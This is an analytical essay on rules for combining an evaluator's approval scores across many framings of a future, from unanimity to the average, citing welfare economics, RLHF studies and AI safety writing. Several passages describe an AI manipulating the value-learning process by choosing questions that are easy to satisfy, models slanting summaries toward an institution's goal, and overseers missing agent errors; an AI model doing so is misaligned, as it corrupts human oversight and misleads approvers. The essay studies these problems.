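# Approving a future described in many ways: rules between unanimity and the average

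## One future, many descriptions, one verdict

Anyone who has to approve a plan judges the future it leads to from a description. Every future has many true descriptions, and the same person may approve it under one description and reject it under another. An aggregation rule combines these answers into a single verdict. The strictest rule approves a future only if it passes under every description, the most familiar rule takes an average, and several others lie between the two. Most of these come from welfare economics, financial risk measurement and machine learning, where they were wanted for other purposes, so how well they work here is an open question.

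Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, illustrates the difficulty with a 1948 American survey experiment that asked whether "communist" journalists should be free to report from the United States. Hyman and Sheatsley published it in 1950. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) reports that 37 percent of respondents said yes when this question came first, compared with 73 percent of those who were first asked whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters.

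The two figures come from two groups of people who were asked the same questions in a different order, so they don't show people changing their minds. Stark and colleagues attribute the gap to a norm of evenhandedness. On their account, a respondent who has just said that Russia should let American reporters in finds it awkward to keep Russian reporters out. This explanation applies only to people who accept the norm, favour one side to begin with, and had not already thought of fairness themselves. The gap was considerably smaller when Schuman and Presser studied the same pair of questions in 1980, but Stark and colleagues found similar order effects with other pairs of questions in the United States and 11 other countries.

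Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask which figure was the American public's real opinion. Some respondents had firm views on press freedom or national security, but most were mildly attached to both, and the first question evoked one attachment more strongly than the other. Armstrong calls their values underdetermined. A less sceptical reading is that the 73 percent had thought of something relevant that the 37 percent had overlooked, which made theirs the better considered answer. The survey results don't show which reading is right, and the same doubt arises whenever two descriptions of a future get different answers.

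### Rewordings and selections

A *framing* is one description of a future, made by choosing which true features to mention and how to word them. The *evaluator* is the person or model that reads the framing and judges the future. False descriptions are a separate problem.

Suppose a plan would end a city's water shortage by flooding an inhabited valley. "Nine in ten of the valley's households keep their homes" and "one in ten of the valley's households loses its home" are rewordings of each other, because they carry the same information. A framing about the reliable water supply and a framing about the drowned villages are selections, because both are true but they mention different things. Researchers in political communication make much the same distinction. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, calls rewordings equivalence frames and selections emphasis frames, and reports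 that about nine in ten of the frames in political framing experiments are emphasis frames.

The distinction matters because only one sort of disagreement suggests a fault in the evaluator. An evaluator who accepts "nine in ten keep their homes" and refuses "one in ten loses its home" looks plainly inconsistent. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who made framing effects famous, held that rational choice requires equivalent descriptions to lead to identical decisions. An evaluator who accepts the water supply and refuses the drowned villages may be perfectly reasonable, because they learned about the villages only from the second description.

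Logically equivalent descriptions can still give a listener different information. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, start from the standard examples: a treatment with 80 percent survival or 20 percent mortality, and beef that is 75 percent lean or 25 percent fat. In each case, the listener also learns which wording the speaker chose. Suppose some background fact C makes a speaker more likely to choose wording A, so that P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C). If the only alternative is wording B, Bayes' theorem implies that P(C | "A") > P(C | "B"), so a listener who hears A has more reason to believe C than one who hears B. For example, a doctor who talks about survival is more likely to regard 80 percent as a high rate, and a patient who takes the hint is not being irrational. Sher and McKenzie therefore want to require identical decisions only where descriptions convey the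 same information, including such hints.

If an evaluator deciding whether to approve a future knows that a program mechanically produces both wordings of every statement, the choice of wording carries no hint, and the evaluator has no excuse for answering them differently. There may be an excuse if an interested party picked the wording, because that choice could carry a hint.

The line also blurs from the other side, when a supposed rewording adds or removes a fact. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a large test of whether language models decide differently when the wording changes but the facts stay fixed. One of their illustrations turns "a post with harmful ideology" into "a contested idea raising an open debate". They count these as two wordings of the same facts. One could object that only the first phrase tells the reader that the ideology does harm.

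A description can also be slanted without leaving any facts out. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 language-model configurations 160 invented decisions, each with three favourable and three adverse facts. Every model summarised each decision twice, once neutrally and once for an institution with a goal such as raising enrolment. The models almost never left facts out because of the goal. On the measure of selection, where dropping one of the three adverse facts would count as 0.33, no model shifted by more than about 0.03 on average. But favourable facts moved forward, and the wording shifted towards the institution's goal by 0.15 to 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. An example of such wording is calling a maximum of $8,900 "just $8,900". Checking only that all six facts were present would have caught little of this. The study did not test how the summaries affected readers'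 decisions.

### When the verdict steers an AI

A pollster can report both figures without choosing between them, but anyone who uses the answer to train or direct an AI has to act on one.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes the basic plan, which is to ask people many questions about which actions or outcomes are better, train a model on the answers, and have the AI act in ways that model rates highly. The paper predicts that different ways of asking will interact differently with human biases and produce answers of different quality. Developers already do something like this when they train language models on human ratings, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the field for arguing about how to combine the ratings without first asking whether they are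 preferences at all. One of its tests for a genuine preference is whether it stays the same when the question is reworded without changing its meaning.

They don't conclude that every inconsistency is worthless. If someone chooses A over B in 75 percent of contexts, that may be a weak preference for A, and training on it can be defensible. But if the answer depends on the surface wording or the order of presentation, training on it makes the model sensitive to them. Replacing the human evaluator with a model doesn't help either, because the models that Hwang and colleagues tested reversed 28.6 percent of their decisions on average under a new framing.

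The same problem arises more immediately when someone approves a specific plan. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who sees only a high-level plan cannot catch an error in its details, while an operator who sees every action may miss the one that matters among hundreds. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies on how the display of an AI agent's work affects the way people check it. With the existing wordy display, participants missed small errors with large effects. Designs that drew attention to the agent's steps gave useful context but could also encourage people to rely on the agent too much.

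And whoever picks the framing may in effect be picking the verdict. That could be the AI itself. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, considers agents that acquire their values through some process and can also manipulate that process. An agent of this kind that learns what people want by asking them has a reason to ask the question whose answer is easiest to satisfy. Armstrong solves the problem fully for agents that keep a probability distribution over possible goals, but allows that this may be too restrictive a design. (An AI might also search for futures that happen to describe well, which is a different problem from describing a given future flatteringly.)

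The natural remedy is to ask in many ways and combine the answers. In *a small example of one step hypotheticals*, Armstrong imagines one person saying what they would pay for a small violin, at various times and under various phrasings. The prices vary widely, and the obvious way to reconcile them is to take the mean, about 5.5. But Armstrong notes that the mean ignores patterns in the answers. *One-step hypothetical preferences* similarly predicts that answers will contradict each other depending on phrasing and timing, but not at random, and that the way they do so is informative. Any rule for combining answers keeps only some of that information.

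### Scores, the bar and two ways of being wrong

The evaluator reads each framing and gives the future an *approval score* from 0 to 100. With n framings, the same future gets n scores, s₁ to sₙ. The *bar* is the score a future must reach for approval, which is 50 in the examples. A rule takes the scores and the bar and returns approve or reject.

The rule can err by approving an unacceptable future (a *false approval*) or by rejecting an acceptable one (a *false rejection*). Making a rule stricter, for instance by raising the bar, can only remove false approvals and add false rejections, so a rule can trivially avoid all false approvals by rejecting every future.

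The words "in fact" in these definitions assume that a future has a right verdict, which is questionable, particularly if Armstrong is right that many values are underdetermined. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* offers one standard, which is the answer a person would give if they had all the relevant knowledge, had their biases pointed out to them, and could think for as long as they liked. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. The paper acknowledges that it may not be well defined for actual humans and predicts that people will still disagree even there. Some futures, then, may have no right verdict, and the two kinds of error make sense only for those that do.

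False approvals and false rejections need not be equally bad. The same paper argues that for long-term safety, doing nothing is usually a tolerable fallback, which means delaying, gathering more data and letting people deliberate further. On that view, a false rejection means a missed opportunity while a false approval could lead to catastrophe, so a strict rule looks attractive. The paper's counterexample is a driver whose brakes have failed and who must swerve left or right at once. Rejecting both options is also a choice, and probably the worst one. How strict a rule should be therefore depends on what happens after a rejection, which cannot be determined from the scores.

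### Votes or scores

A rule can use the scores themselves or only whether each score reaches the bar, in which case each framing contributes a yes/no vote.

Counting votes requires less consistency from the evaluator than averaging scores. The line between acceptable and unacceptable has to fall in the same place under every framing, but the rest of the scale can stretch or shrink without changing the votes. Suppose a future scores 40 under one framing and 65 under another. The average is 52.5, which is above the bar. If the evaluator marks a little less generously under the second framing and gives 55, the average drops to 47.5 and the future fails. The votes are one yes and one no in both cases.

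A rule that averages scores needs a common scale across framings, and there is reason to doubt that evaluators use one. Ghafouri and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which different people read one scale differently. When asked how "helpful" an answer is, one rater scores how informative it is, another how emotionally supportive it is, and another whether anyone could act on it. Averaging their scores is misleading, and retesting won't reveal the problem because each rater may be entirely consistent. A single evaluator could likewise change what it scores from one framing to the next, judging the economy when the framing is about jobs and nature when it is about rivers. If it gave the first framing 70 and the second 30, it isn't obvious that the future should get 50.

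Votes don't record how far a score was from passing. A score of 46 and a score of 4 both count as a no, although the first future nearly passed and the second appalled the evaluator. This is a serious loss if the purpose of collecting many framings is to find out whether any of them reveals something terrible.

### Four futures and five rules

Four invented futures make the rules easier to compare. Each future has ten framings, and each framing has a weight of one tenth.

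| Future | Approval scores | Yes votes at a bar of 50 | What is true of it | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 nine times, 5 once | 9 of 10 | It is sound | Approve |
| B | 46 nine times, 100 once | 1 of 10 | It is poor | Reject |
| C | 85 seven times, 10 three times | 7 of 10 | It has a real flaw | Reject |
| D | 80 nine times, 5 once | 9 of 10 | Its one damning description is right | Reject |

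These scores are invented, only to show how the rules differ, and real scores would be much messier. In A, one framing makes a sound future look dreadful, and in B, one framing makes a poor future look perfect. C has a flaw serious enough to make it unacceptable. D has the same scores as A, so any rule that uses only scores must treat the two alike and give the wrong verdict on one of them.

The rules are these:

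- Under the unanimity rule, a future passes only if its score reaches the bar under every framing, so the lowest score decides.
- Under the mean rule, it passes if the average score over all framings reaches the bar.
- Under the required-share rule, it passes if at least a fixed share of framings, say 80 percent, reach the bar, which amounts to requiring that a chosen quantile of the scores reach it.
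- The worst-fraction average is the average of only the lowest-scoring fraction of framings, say the lowest 30 percent, and the future passes if that average reaches the bar (in finance this is conditional value-at-risk, CVaR, or expected shortfall).
- The soft minimum is a smooth average that gives low scores exponentially more weight, with a parameter β, the sharpness, that takes it from the mean when β is near zero towards the lowest score as β grows.

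The unanimity and required-share rules need only votes, while the other three need scores on a scale that means the same thing under every framing.

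## The two ends: unanimity and the average

The unanimity rule rejects a future that fails under even one framing, while the mean rule lets a high score under one framing make up for a low score under another. The best argument for unanimity comes from economists who wanted to judge a person's welfare from inconsistent choices. AI safety researchers made the best argument for the average while studying what an AI should do when it is unsure what people value.

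### Never overruling the evaluator

Economists usually judge whether a change makes someone better off by asking what that person would choose. This method gives conflicting answers when the person picks x over y on one occasion and y over x on another. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose keeping the method but using only choices that don't conflict. Their *unambiguous choice relation*, written P*, ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

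"Never" covers every menu that contains both options. It also covers every *ancillary condition*, which is their term for a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but has no bearing on how good the options are. Examples are the time of the choice, the way someone presents the options, and the label "status quo" on one of them. If C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose from menu X under ancillary condition d, the definition is:

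x P* y if and only if y is not in C(X, d), for every X and d where X contains both x and y.

Framings that are only rewordings are ancillary conditions in this sense. Selections, which report different facts, fit less well because Bernheim and Rangel count what a person knows about the options as part of the menu. In their terms, someone who has heard about the drowned villages faces a different menu from someone who has heard only about the water supply.

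They prove two things about P* that make it attractive. The first is that it has no cycles. Suppose it ranked a above b, b above c, and c above a, and offer the person all three. They can't choose b, because a is available. They can't choose c, because b is available, or a, because c is available. But they have to choose something, so the cycle is impossible, and the same argument works for a cycle of any length. This matters because anyone who followed a cyclic ranking could go on making "improvements" forever and end up where they started. (P* can still have gaps. Someone might choose a over b, b over c and c over a in pairs, and a when all three are on offer. P* then ranks a above b and b above c, but doesn't rank a against c.)

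The second result is that P* is the most discerning criterion that never overrules choice. A criterion overrules choice if it implies that the person could have done better than an option they chose. If another criterion ranks x above y and P* does not, then by the definition of P* the person chose y in some situation where x was available. The other criterion therefore implies that this choice was a mistake.

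This applies to approval if we treat a yes as choosing the future over the fallback, which is whatever happens if the future is rejected. P* then ranks the future above the fallback only if the evaluator says yes under every framing, which is exactly when the unanimity rule approves. A rule that approves in any other case has to treat at least one of the evaluator's answers as an error. The mean rule does this when it approves future A despite the score of 5. There may be good reasons to ignore that score, but the mean rule doesn't require any. This seems to be the strongest argument for unanimity.

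However, it supports only half of the unanimity rule. When framings disagree, P* ranks neither the future nor the fallback above the other, and Bernheim and Rangel advise living with the ambiguity. The unanimity rule instead rejects the future, so the one no outweighs the nine yeses. This requires the further premise that the fallback is the safer choice when in doubt, which is often true, but not for the driver whose brakes have failed.

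### What more framings do to unanimity

Adding framings can only remove rankings from P*. If a person never chooses y over x in twenty situations, they never do so in any ten of them, but a person who never does so in ten situations may do so in the next ten. Under the unanimity rule, asking in more ways can therefore turn an approval into a rejection but never the reverse. Bernheim and Rangel accept that P* "may be extremely coarse" if choices conflict badly enough.

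Some arithmetic suggests how fast this can happen. Suppose an acceptable future passes under each framing with probability 0.95, independently of the others. It passes all of n framings with probability 0.95ⁿ:

| Number of framings | Chance that an acceptable future passes all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 8% |

If a future must be approved under all 20 framings, an evaluator who correctly approves acceptable futures 19 times out of 20 under each framing still rejects nearly two thirds of them. To approve 95 percent of them, the evaluator could make a wrong rejection only about once in 390 times under each framing.

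This result depends heavily on the framings being independent. If the same few futures attract all the refusals, the pass rate could stay as high as 95 percent however many framings there are. The arithmetic also favors unanimity in one way. Suppose a future is unacceptable and each framing has only a 30 percent chance of revealing this. The chance that at least one of 20 independent framings does so is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9 percent. Unanimity thus combines weak tests into a very strong one, but a false alarm from any framing is enough to reject an acceptable future.

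Mandler (2014), in *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics*, makes a related complaint about whole economies. An allocation (a division of goods among people) is Pareto optimal if no alternative makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. When "better" has to hold under every frame, a small difference in preferences between frames can make every allocation Pareto optimal. Correcting a small distortion in the economy then doesn't count as an improvement, so no policy response is justified under this standard.

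Bernheim and Rangel answered an earlier version of this complaint by proving that as a person's inconsistencies shrink, P* converges on the ordinary ranking that economists would use for a consistent person, and the set of Pareto optima shrinks towards its usual size. The two positions can be reconciled, because unanimity handles small improvements badly, since any framing that shifts the answer slightly can reverse them, but handles large ones much better. If no framing moves a score by more than 10 points from its usual level, a future that usually scores 65 will pass under all of them, and one that usually scores 53 may well not. The main difficulty is with futures like A, where a single framing moves the score by 75 points.

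Bernheim and Rangel's own remedy for too much conflict is to discard suspect choices. Suppose someone chooses x when they hear the options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If it turns out that the room was dark, it makes sense to go by the choice of x. Their other example is American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way and step in front of traffic, which nobody would take as evidence that they wanted to be hit. In both cases the ground for discarding the choice is that the person misunderstood the options, and one can check this by, for example, testing what they knew. (They also consider following whichever choice is more common, but see problems with it.)

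For framings, this would mean dropping any description that left the evaluator misinformed. The test has to depend on what the evaluator understood, not on their answer. Otherwise one could discard every framing that gave an unwelcome no, and unanimity among the rest would be meaningless.

### How much unanimity decides in practice

Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, tried P* on two sets of real choices. In the first, an experiment, 102 students chose between plans for receiving €48 in instalments over the following months. The plans came in two groups of four, and each student chose from every possible menu within each group, 22 menus in all. The second set was ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 single-person American households, which Bouacida and Martin added up into monthly bundles of six kinds of food and drink.

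Fifty-three percent of the students and all of the households made choices that contained at least one cycle. P* still gave clear guidance for these inconsistent choosers. It left an average of 1.32 options per menu for the students, whose menus averaged about 2.5 options, and 1.31 for the households. Bouacida and Martin had expected it to do much worse.

Approval is a choice between two options, the future and the fallback, so the share of pairs that P* could rank is more relevant than the number of options left on a menu. For the inconsistent students, P* ranked 80 percent of pairs on average, but half or fewer for 9 percent of them. For the households, it ranked 99.2 percent of pairs. Even so, 19 percent of the households had cycles in P*, which is possible because the data don't include their choices from every menu.

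These figures show that a unanimity requirement need not be useless for people who contradict themselves. They are weaker evidence about descriptions, because the data vary the menu, the occasion of choice and, for groceries, the prices, but not the wording. There were also few chances to disagree. Any two payment plans from the same group appeared together on only four menus. A household's 120 monthly bundles make 7,140 pairs, but the choices about any one pair could conflict only through the two months in which the household bought those bundles. By contrast, twenty framings give an evaluator twenty chances to say no. Bouacida and Martin warn that P* might be less decisive where someone manipulates the framing more actively.

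### Putting the reason for caution into the average

Armstrong (2021), in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, defends the average against the minimum in a different setting. An AI has many candidate *utility functions*, each of which scores how good every outcome is, and the AI doesn't know which one captures what people value. A cautious AI could maximise the lowest score that any candidate gives, or it could maximise the average score, weighted by how likely each candidate is to be right, which Armstrong calls a Bayesian mix.

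Armstrong argues that anyone who prefers the minimum needs a reason to think it will work better, and that this reason can be used to improve the mix. Someone who objects that the mix runs into some problem can estimate how bad the problem is and how much it would be worth giving up to avoid it, and these numbers can go into the average.

His example has three kinds of variable. Valuable variables add to the total in proportion to their size. Necessary variables, such as the existence of conscious minds, have to stay above zero or the valuable ones count for nothing. Dangerous variables, such as those that track suffering, do exponentially growing harm as they go below zero. Each candidate utility function then has the form

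U = (sum of the valuable variables) × (1 if all necessary variables are above zero, otherwise 0) − (sum of e⁻ᵛ over the dangerous variables v).

For each kind of variable, the AI has a list of N candidates and knows that n of them really belong there, but not which (N and n can differ between kinds). In the average, a variable v on the dangerous list contributes −(n/N)e⁻ᵛ. If only one in a hundred of the listed variables is really dangerous and v falls to −20, the penalty is still nearly five million. The average is already very cautious about this kind of variable because the utility functions being averaged are.

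The mix and the minimum handle the necessary variables differently. Suppose the list has a trillion trillion candidates and only one of them is necessary. Letting a single candidate fall below zero almost certainly does no harm, and the mix counts it as a tiny risk. The minimum treats every candidate as if it were the necessary one, so an AI that follows it would give up any gain, however large, to keep all of them positive. If one candidate were already below zero, the AI would even sacrifice almost everything of value for a minute chance of bringing that candidate back up. The unanimity rule has the same fault when there are very many framings, since it treats each of them as if it might be the one that reveals the truth, however unlikely that is.

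Armstrong's earlier essay *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* shows how an average can behave almost like a minimum when caution is justified. People care about 5 known variables and about 100 out of another 1,000, and the AI doesn't know which 100. It has limited resources for raising them, and some "stiff" variables take 40 times as much to raise as the rest. If the goal is the mean of the 105 variables that matter, the AI puts most of its resources into the known five and almost none into the stiff ones. Armstrong then changes the goal to the *lowest* of the 105, still averaging over the uncertainty about which they are. With only a few stiff variables, the AI gambles that none of them matters. With 40, the chance of that is below 2 percent, and the AI behaves almost as if it had to protect all 1,005.

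Armstrong describes the general argument as "not fully proven". He also worries that people who try to write down all their trade-offs may outsmart themselves, in which case a crude minimum could be safer than an elaborate mix. He concedes that the model with stiff variables doesn't really deal with adversaries, who in the case of framings would include anyone who plants one.

The mean rule is a very crude version of Armstrong's mix. It gives all framings the same weight and uses their scores unadjusted. Because scores run only from 0 to 100, a single framing can't lower the mean much. With ten framings, a future that scores 56 under nine of them passes even if it scores 0 under the tenth.

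A better way to combine the scores would account for what the low score represents. Suppose approving a future gains 30 points over the fallback if its nine favourable framings are right, and loses L points if the one damning framing is right, which has probability p. Approving is worthwhile on average if (1 − p) × 30 > p × L, which means p < 30/(30 + L). If L is 45, the distance from a score of 5 up to the bar, approval is worthwhile if p is below 40 percent. If the damning framing describes a catastrophe and L is 3,000, p has to be below about 1 percent, so the average works almost like a veto. Armstrong's argument therefore supports averaging with carefully chosen probabilities and losses, but gives little support to averaging raw scores.

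### How an average can outvote the truth

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, had already objected to an earlier version of Armstrong's case in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Demski worries that the average of many utility functions that are not quite right is itself not quite right. The average may be closer to the truth than any of the individual functions, and so work for longer when an AI pursues it hard, but Demski sees no reason why it shouldn't eventually fail in the same way.

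Demski points out that an AI may completely sacrifice the true utility function, even if it is among the candidates, when doing so increases enough of the others. As a first estimate, the true function needs a weight above one half to be guaranteed any consideration. The same threshold applies to framings when the bar is 50. Suppose one framing, with weight w, reveals that the future is terrible, so the future scores 0 under it and 100 under all the others. The average is 100 × (1 − w), which falls below the bar only if w is more than one half. With ten equally weighted framings, the average is 90, so the future passes even though the one accurate framing shows it is terrible.

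In the comments on the essay, Armstrong answered that this holds only if the true utility function is roughly linear in resources. If it drops steeply whenever some key variable is lost, even a small weight gives it a lot of influence, as the large L did above. Demski agreed that extra information of this kind helps but doubted that it solves the problem entirely. He pictured an AI that searches very widely and finds an odd outcome that most candidates rate extremely highly and a few rate as awful, so that the high ratings outweigh the low ones.

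Demski also asks where the weights come from. Many guarantees for Bayesian methods assume that at least one of the hypotheses is true, and he doubts that people have a true utility function that anyone could write down, let alone include among the hypotheses. Later work narrowed the dispute. The *AISC team report* (2023), from a group at the AI Safety Camp, concludes that maximising the average is always optimal if the AI's beliefs about the true utility function are well calibrated (things it considers 70 percent likely are true about 70 percent of the time), which is a lot to assume.

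Both sides accept that averaging can't help with something that is missing from every candidate. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a theorem that, under fairly general conditions, maximising a simplified measure with limited resources pushes every feature the measure leaves out to its lowest possible level. In one of Neth's examples, the true value of an outcome is happiness plus beauty. The best balance reaches about 3.3 of each, while maximising happiness alone gives about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. Neth adds that this isn't always harmful, since it depends on how low the neglected features can go and where they started. Missing features are a problem for unanimity too, because the plan can pass under every framing if none of the framings mentions the drowned villages.

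Much of Demski's objection concerns an AI that searches for the outcome with the highest average. The objection has less force when the evaluator judges a plan that nobody chose for its score. In both cases, though, averaging lets some judgments be outvoted by the others.

Armstrong seems right that a minimum is a poor substitute for knowing how likely and how bad each problem is. Someone who has trustworthy estimates of both should use them. Demski seems right that people often don't have them, and an average with the wrong weights can give little or no influence to the only framing that matters. Equal weights aren't neutral, because they imply that a lone dissenting framing out of ten deserves a tenth of the influence, whatever it has revealed. Unanimity rests on an equally strong assumption, that the most damning framing is always right.

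### The four futures under both rules

| Future | Right verdict | Lowest score | Unanimity rule | Average score | Mean rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Approve | 5 | Reject | 72.5 | Approve |
| B | Reject | 46 | Reject | 51.4 | Approve |
| C | Reject | 10 | Reject | 62.5 | Approve |
| D | Reject | 5 | Reject | 72.5 | Approve |

Unanimity rejects all four futures and the mean approves all four. Unanimity is wrong only about A, while the mean is wrong about the other three. This tally is weak evidence about which rule is better, because three of the four invented futures happen to be unacceptable. With three sound futures like A and one like D, unanimity would make three errors and the mean one.

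The mean wrongly approves B and C, for different reasons. B scores 46 under nine of its ten framings, four points short of passing each time, but a single perfect score lifts its average to 51.4. A rule designed to detect serious flaws would flag C's three scores of 10, but in the mean, its seven scores of 85 more than offset them.

Moving the bar helps the mean rule more than it helps unanimity. At a bar of 65, the mean rule would reject B and C and approve A, and its only error would be D. But it would also reject a future that scored 60 under every framing, even though 60 is well above what the evaluator considers acceptable. Lowering the bar would not help unanimity, because B, the poor future, has the highest minimum of the four and would pass first. A bar low enough to approve A would approve all the others too.

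Demski mentions in passing the alternative of multiplying the scores together, with the weights as exponents. A score of zero under any framing then makes the whole product zero, however high the other scores are. With equal weights, the products are about 60.6 for A and D, 49.7 for B and 44.7 for C, so a bar of 50 gives the right verdict on every future except D. He suspects that the idea has problems of its own. One problem is that the result depends on where zero falls on the scale. If every score and the bar were 20 points higher, B would pass.

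## Requiring approval under a fixed share of descriptions

The required-share rule approves a future if its score reaches the bar under at least k of the n framings, where k is most of n but not all. One framing alone therefore can't block future A or get future B approved. With ten framings and a required share of 80 percent, k is 8, so a future that falls short under two framings is still approved, but one that reaches the bar under only seven is not.

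### Counting votes or reading off a quantile

The same rule can work on scores instead of votes. At least k framings approve a future exactly when its kth highest score reaches the bar. If that score reaches the bar, so do the k − 1 scores ranked above it, and the future has its k approvals. If it falls short, so do all the scores ranked below it, and the future has at most k − 1. When k is 8 out of 10, the deciding score is the third lowest.

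Statisticians call a value picked out by its position in the order a *quantile*, and the median is the best-known example. Setting k = n picks out the lowest score, which gives the unanimity rule, and k = 1 picks out the highest. (Definitions of quantiles differ slightly. Under a common one, the third lowest of ten scores is the quantile for any level above 20 percent and up to 30 percent, so it is safer to state the rule as a count.)

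The two versions can disagree about which of two futures is better. *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 1986) treats them as separate theories of choice, in which an agent maximises either a quantile of utility or the probability that utility exceeds a fixed critical value. Suppose the bar for approval is 50, and one future scores 55 under all ten framings while another scores 80 under eight and 10 under two. The first has more approvals, but the second has the higher third-lowest score. Both pass, so the difference doesn't matter to someone who only has to approve or reject.

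### Disregarding the exceptions

Bernheim and Rangel describe a similar idea as a possible way to draw more rankings from inconsistent choices. Under their *preponderance criterion*, if someone ordinarily chooses x over y and only rarely chooses y over x, we follow the usual choice. They think economists already rely on this criterion, at least implicitly, when they study people who overvalue immediate rewards. Such a person might want to save Friday's pay when asked on any earlier day, but want to spend it when Friday comes. An economist who favors saving is following the preference the person has on most days. Bernheim and Rangel don't adopt the criterion themselves, because they doubt that there is one right way to count conditions of choice and because a rare condition may be the most informative.

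The criterion doesn't specify how rare "rarely" is, or what to do when the answers are more evenly divided. The required-share rule sets a fixed threshold and rejects any future that falls below it. With a required share of 80 percent, it rejects a future even if the evaluator accepts it under 75 percent of framings. Like unanimity, the rule is based on the assumption that rejection is safer when in doubt, but it takes more than one objection to reject a future.

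Counting can produce cycles, which P* never does. Suppose an evaluator ranks five plans a, b, c, d, e under one framing, and each of four further framings moves the previous framing's top plan to the bottom. Then a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, d beats e, and e beats a, each under four of the five framings. Someone who switched plans whenever 80 percent of framings favoured the change could cycle through the five forever. Cycles don't arise when each future is compared only with the same fallback.

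A more formal case for quantiles comes from decision theory. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, studies agents who choose between uncertain actions by comparing one quantile of each action's outcomes. The lowest quantile is the action's worst possible outcome, and the highest is its best. Rostek proves that agents choose by some quantile exactly when their preferences satisfy five conditions. Two are the standard requirements that agents can rank all actions consistently and aren't indifferent between everything. One is a continuity condition, and another ensures that their beliefs about which events are likelier behave like probabilities.

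The remaining, distinctive condition requires every action to have a *pivotal event*, whose outcome settles how good the action is. Changes to the other outcomes don't matter as long as none of them moves from better than the pivotal outcome to worse, or from worse to better. Rostek sums this up as "pick a typical outcome and discard the tails". If framings replace uncertain events, the pivotal framing is the one with the kth highest score. But this condition comes close to restating the rule, and anyone who cares how bad the worst scores are has no reason to accept it.

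Rostek also cites a theorem by Chambers that starts from weaker assumptions and seems more persuasive here. It shows that quantiles are essentially the only rules that use just the order of the outcomes, not the distances between them, and never rank an action lower for having better outcomes across the board. This is a good reason to count approvals for someone who doubts that the distances between scores mean anything but trusts the evaluator to set the bar for approval consistently.

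Machine-learning researchers arrived at a similar compromise for practical reasons. An image classifier should give the same answer when someone changes a picture imperceptibly. Training it against the worst possible change makes it less accurate on ordinary pictures, while training it on typical changes leaves it easy to fool. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) instead train the classifier to be right under all but a small fraction of changes, on the premise that a few rare changes cause most of the difficulty. In a test of robustness to 99 percent of small changes to pictures from a standard collection, their method beat every alternative they tried by six percentage points.

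The analogy with framings is imperfect because an evaluator may reject a future after learning something true and important from the way it was framed. In image classification, a tiny change to a picture of a cat never turns it into a picture of a dog, so every failure is the classifier's mistake.

### Where to set the share

The best value of k follows from how well each framing separates good futures from bad ones. Suppose an acceptable future passes under each framing with probability p, and an unacceptable one with a lower probability q. Suppose too that the framings are independent once we know which kind of future it is. If y of the n framings approve, this result is

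(p/q)ʸ × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))ⁿ⁻ʸ

times as likely for an acceptable future as for an unacceptable one. Let λ be the prior odds that the future is unacceptable, multiplied by the cost of a false approval relative to a false rejection. Approving has the lower expected cost if the ratio above is larger than λ. Taking logarithms and solving for y shows that the best rule is to require k approvals, where k is the smallest whole number that is at least

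[ln λ + n ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))] / ln[p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p))].

Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, derived this formula for systems such as relay circuits, whose parts can fail to close or fail to open, and noted that the same mathematics describes a committee whose fallible members judge good and bad projects. *Are qualified majority rules special?* justifies special majorities in a similar way, for a group whose members want the same thing but judge the facts differently. In that setting, the best majority depends on the initial bias towards the status quo, the members' ability and the size of the group.

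If p = 0.95 and q = 0.6, each framing exposes an unacceptable future 40 percent of the time. A yes multiplies the odds that the future is acceptable by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6, and a no divides them by 0.4/0.05, or 8. One no cancels about four and a half yeses, so the evidence is evenly balanced when about 82 percent of framings produce a yes.

| Number of framings | Approvals required if λ = 1 | Approvals required if λ = 1,000 |
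|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | Reject every future |
| 20 | 17 | 20 |
| 50 | 41 | 44 |
| 100 | 82 | 85 |
| 1,000 | 820 | 822 |

A λ of 1,000 could mean that the future is as likely to be acceptable as not, but that a false approval would be a thousand times as bad as a false rejection. It takes about 15 yeses to outweigh a λ that high. With only ten framings, even ten approvals are not enough, and the best policy is to reject everything. With 16 to 20 framings, the best rule is unanimity. With more than 20, those 15 yeses become a smaller fraction of the total, and the required share falls towards 82 percent. Sah proves that, in general, the required share (before rounding) falls as n grows if λ is above 1 and rises if λ is below 1.

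High stakes are therefore a good argument for unanimity only when there are few framings. With 100 independent framings and λ = 1,000, requiring 85 approvals wrongly rejects about one acceptable future in 27,000 and wrongly approves about one unacceptable future in 20 million. Unanimity would reject more than 99 percent of acceptable futures.

The exception is p = 1, where an acceptable future never fails under any framing. A single no then proves that the future is unacceptable, so unanimity remains best however many framings there are. But p has to be extremely close to 1 for this to be a good approximation. The share of yeses at which the evidence balances is 88 percent at p = 0.99 and only 92 percent at p = 0.999. The share also depends on q. If each framing exposed 70 percent of unacceptable futures instead of 40 percent, the share would fall from 82 to 70 percent.

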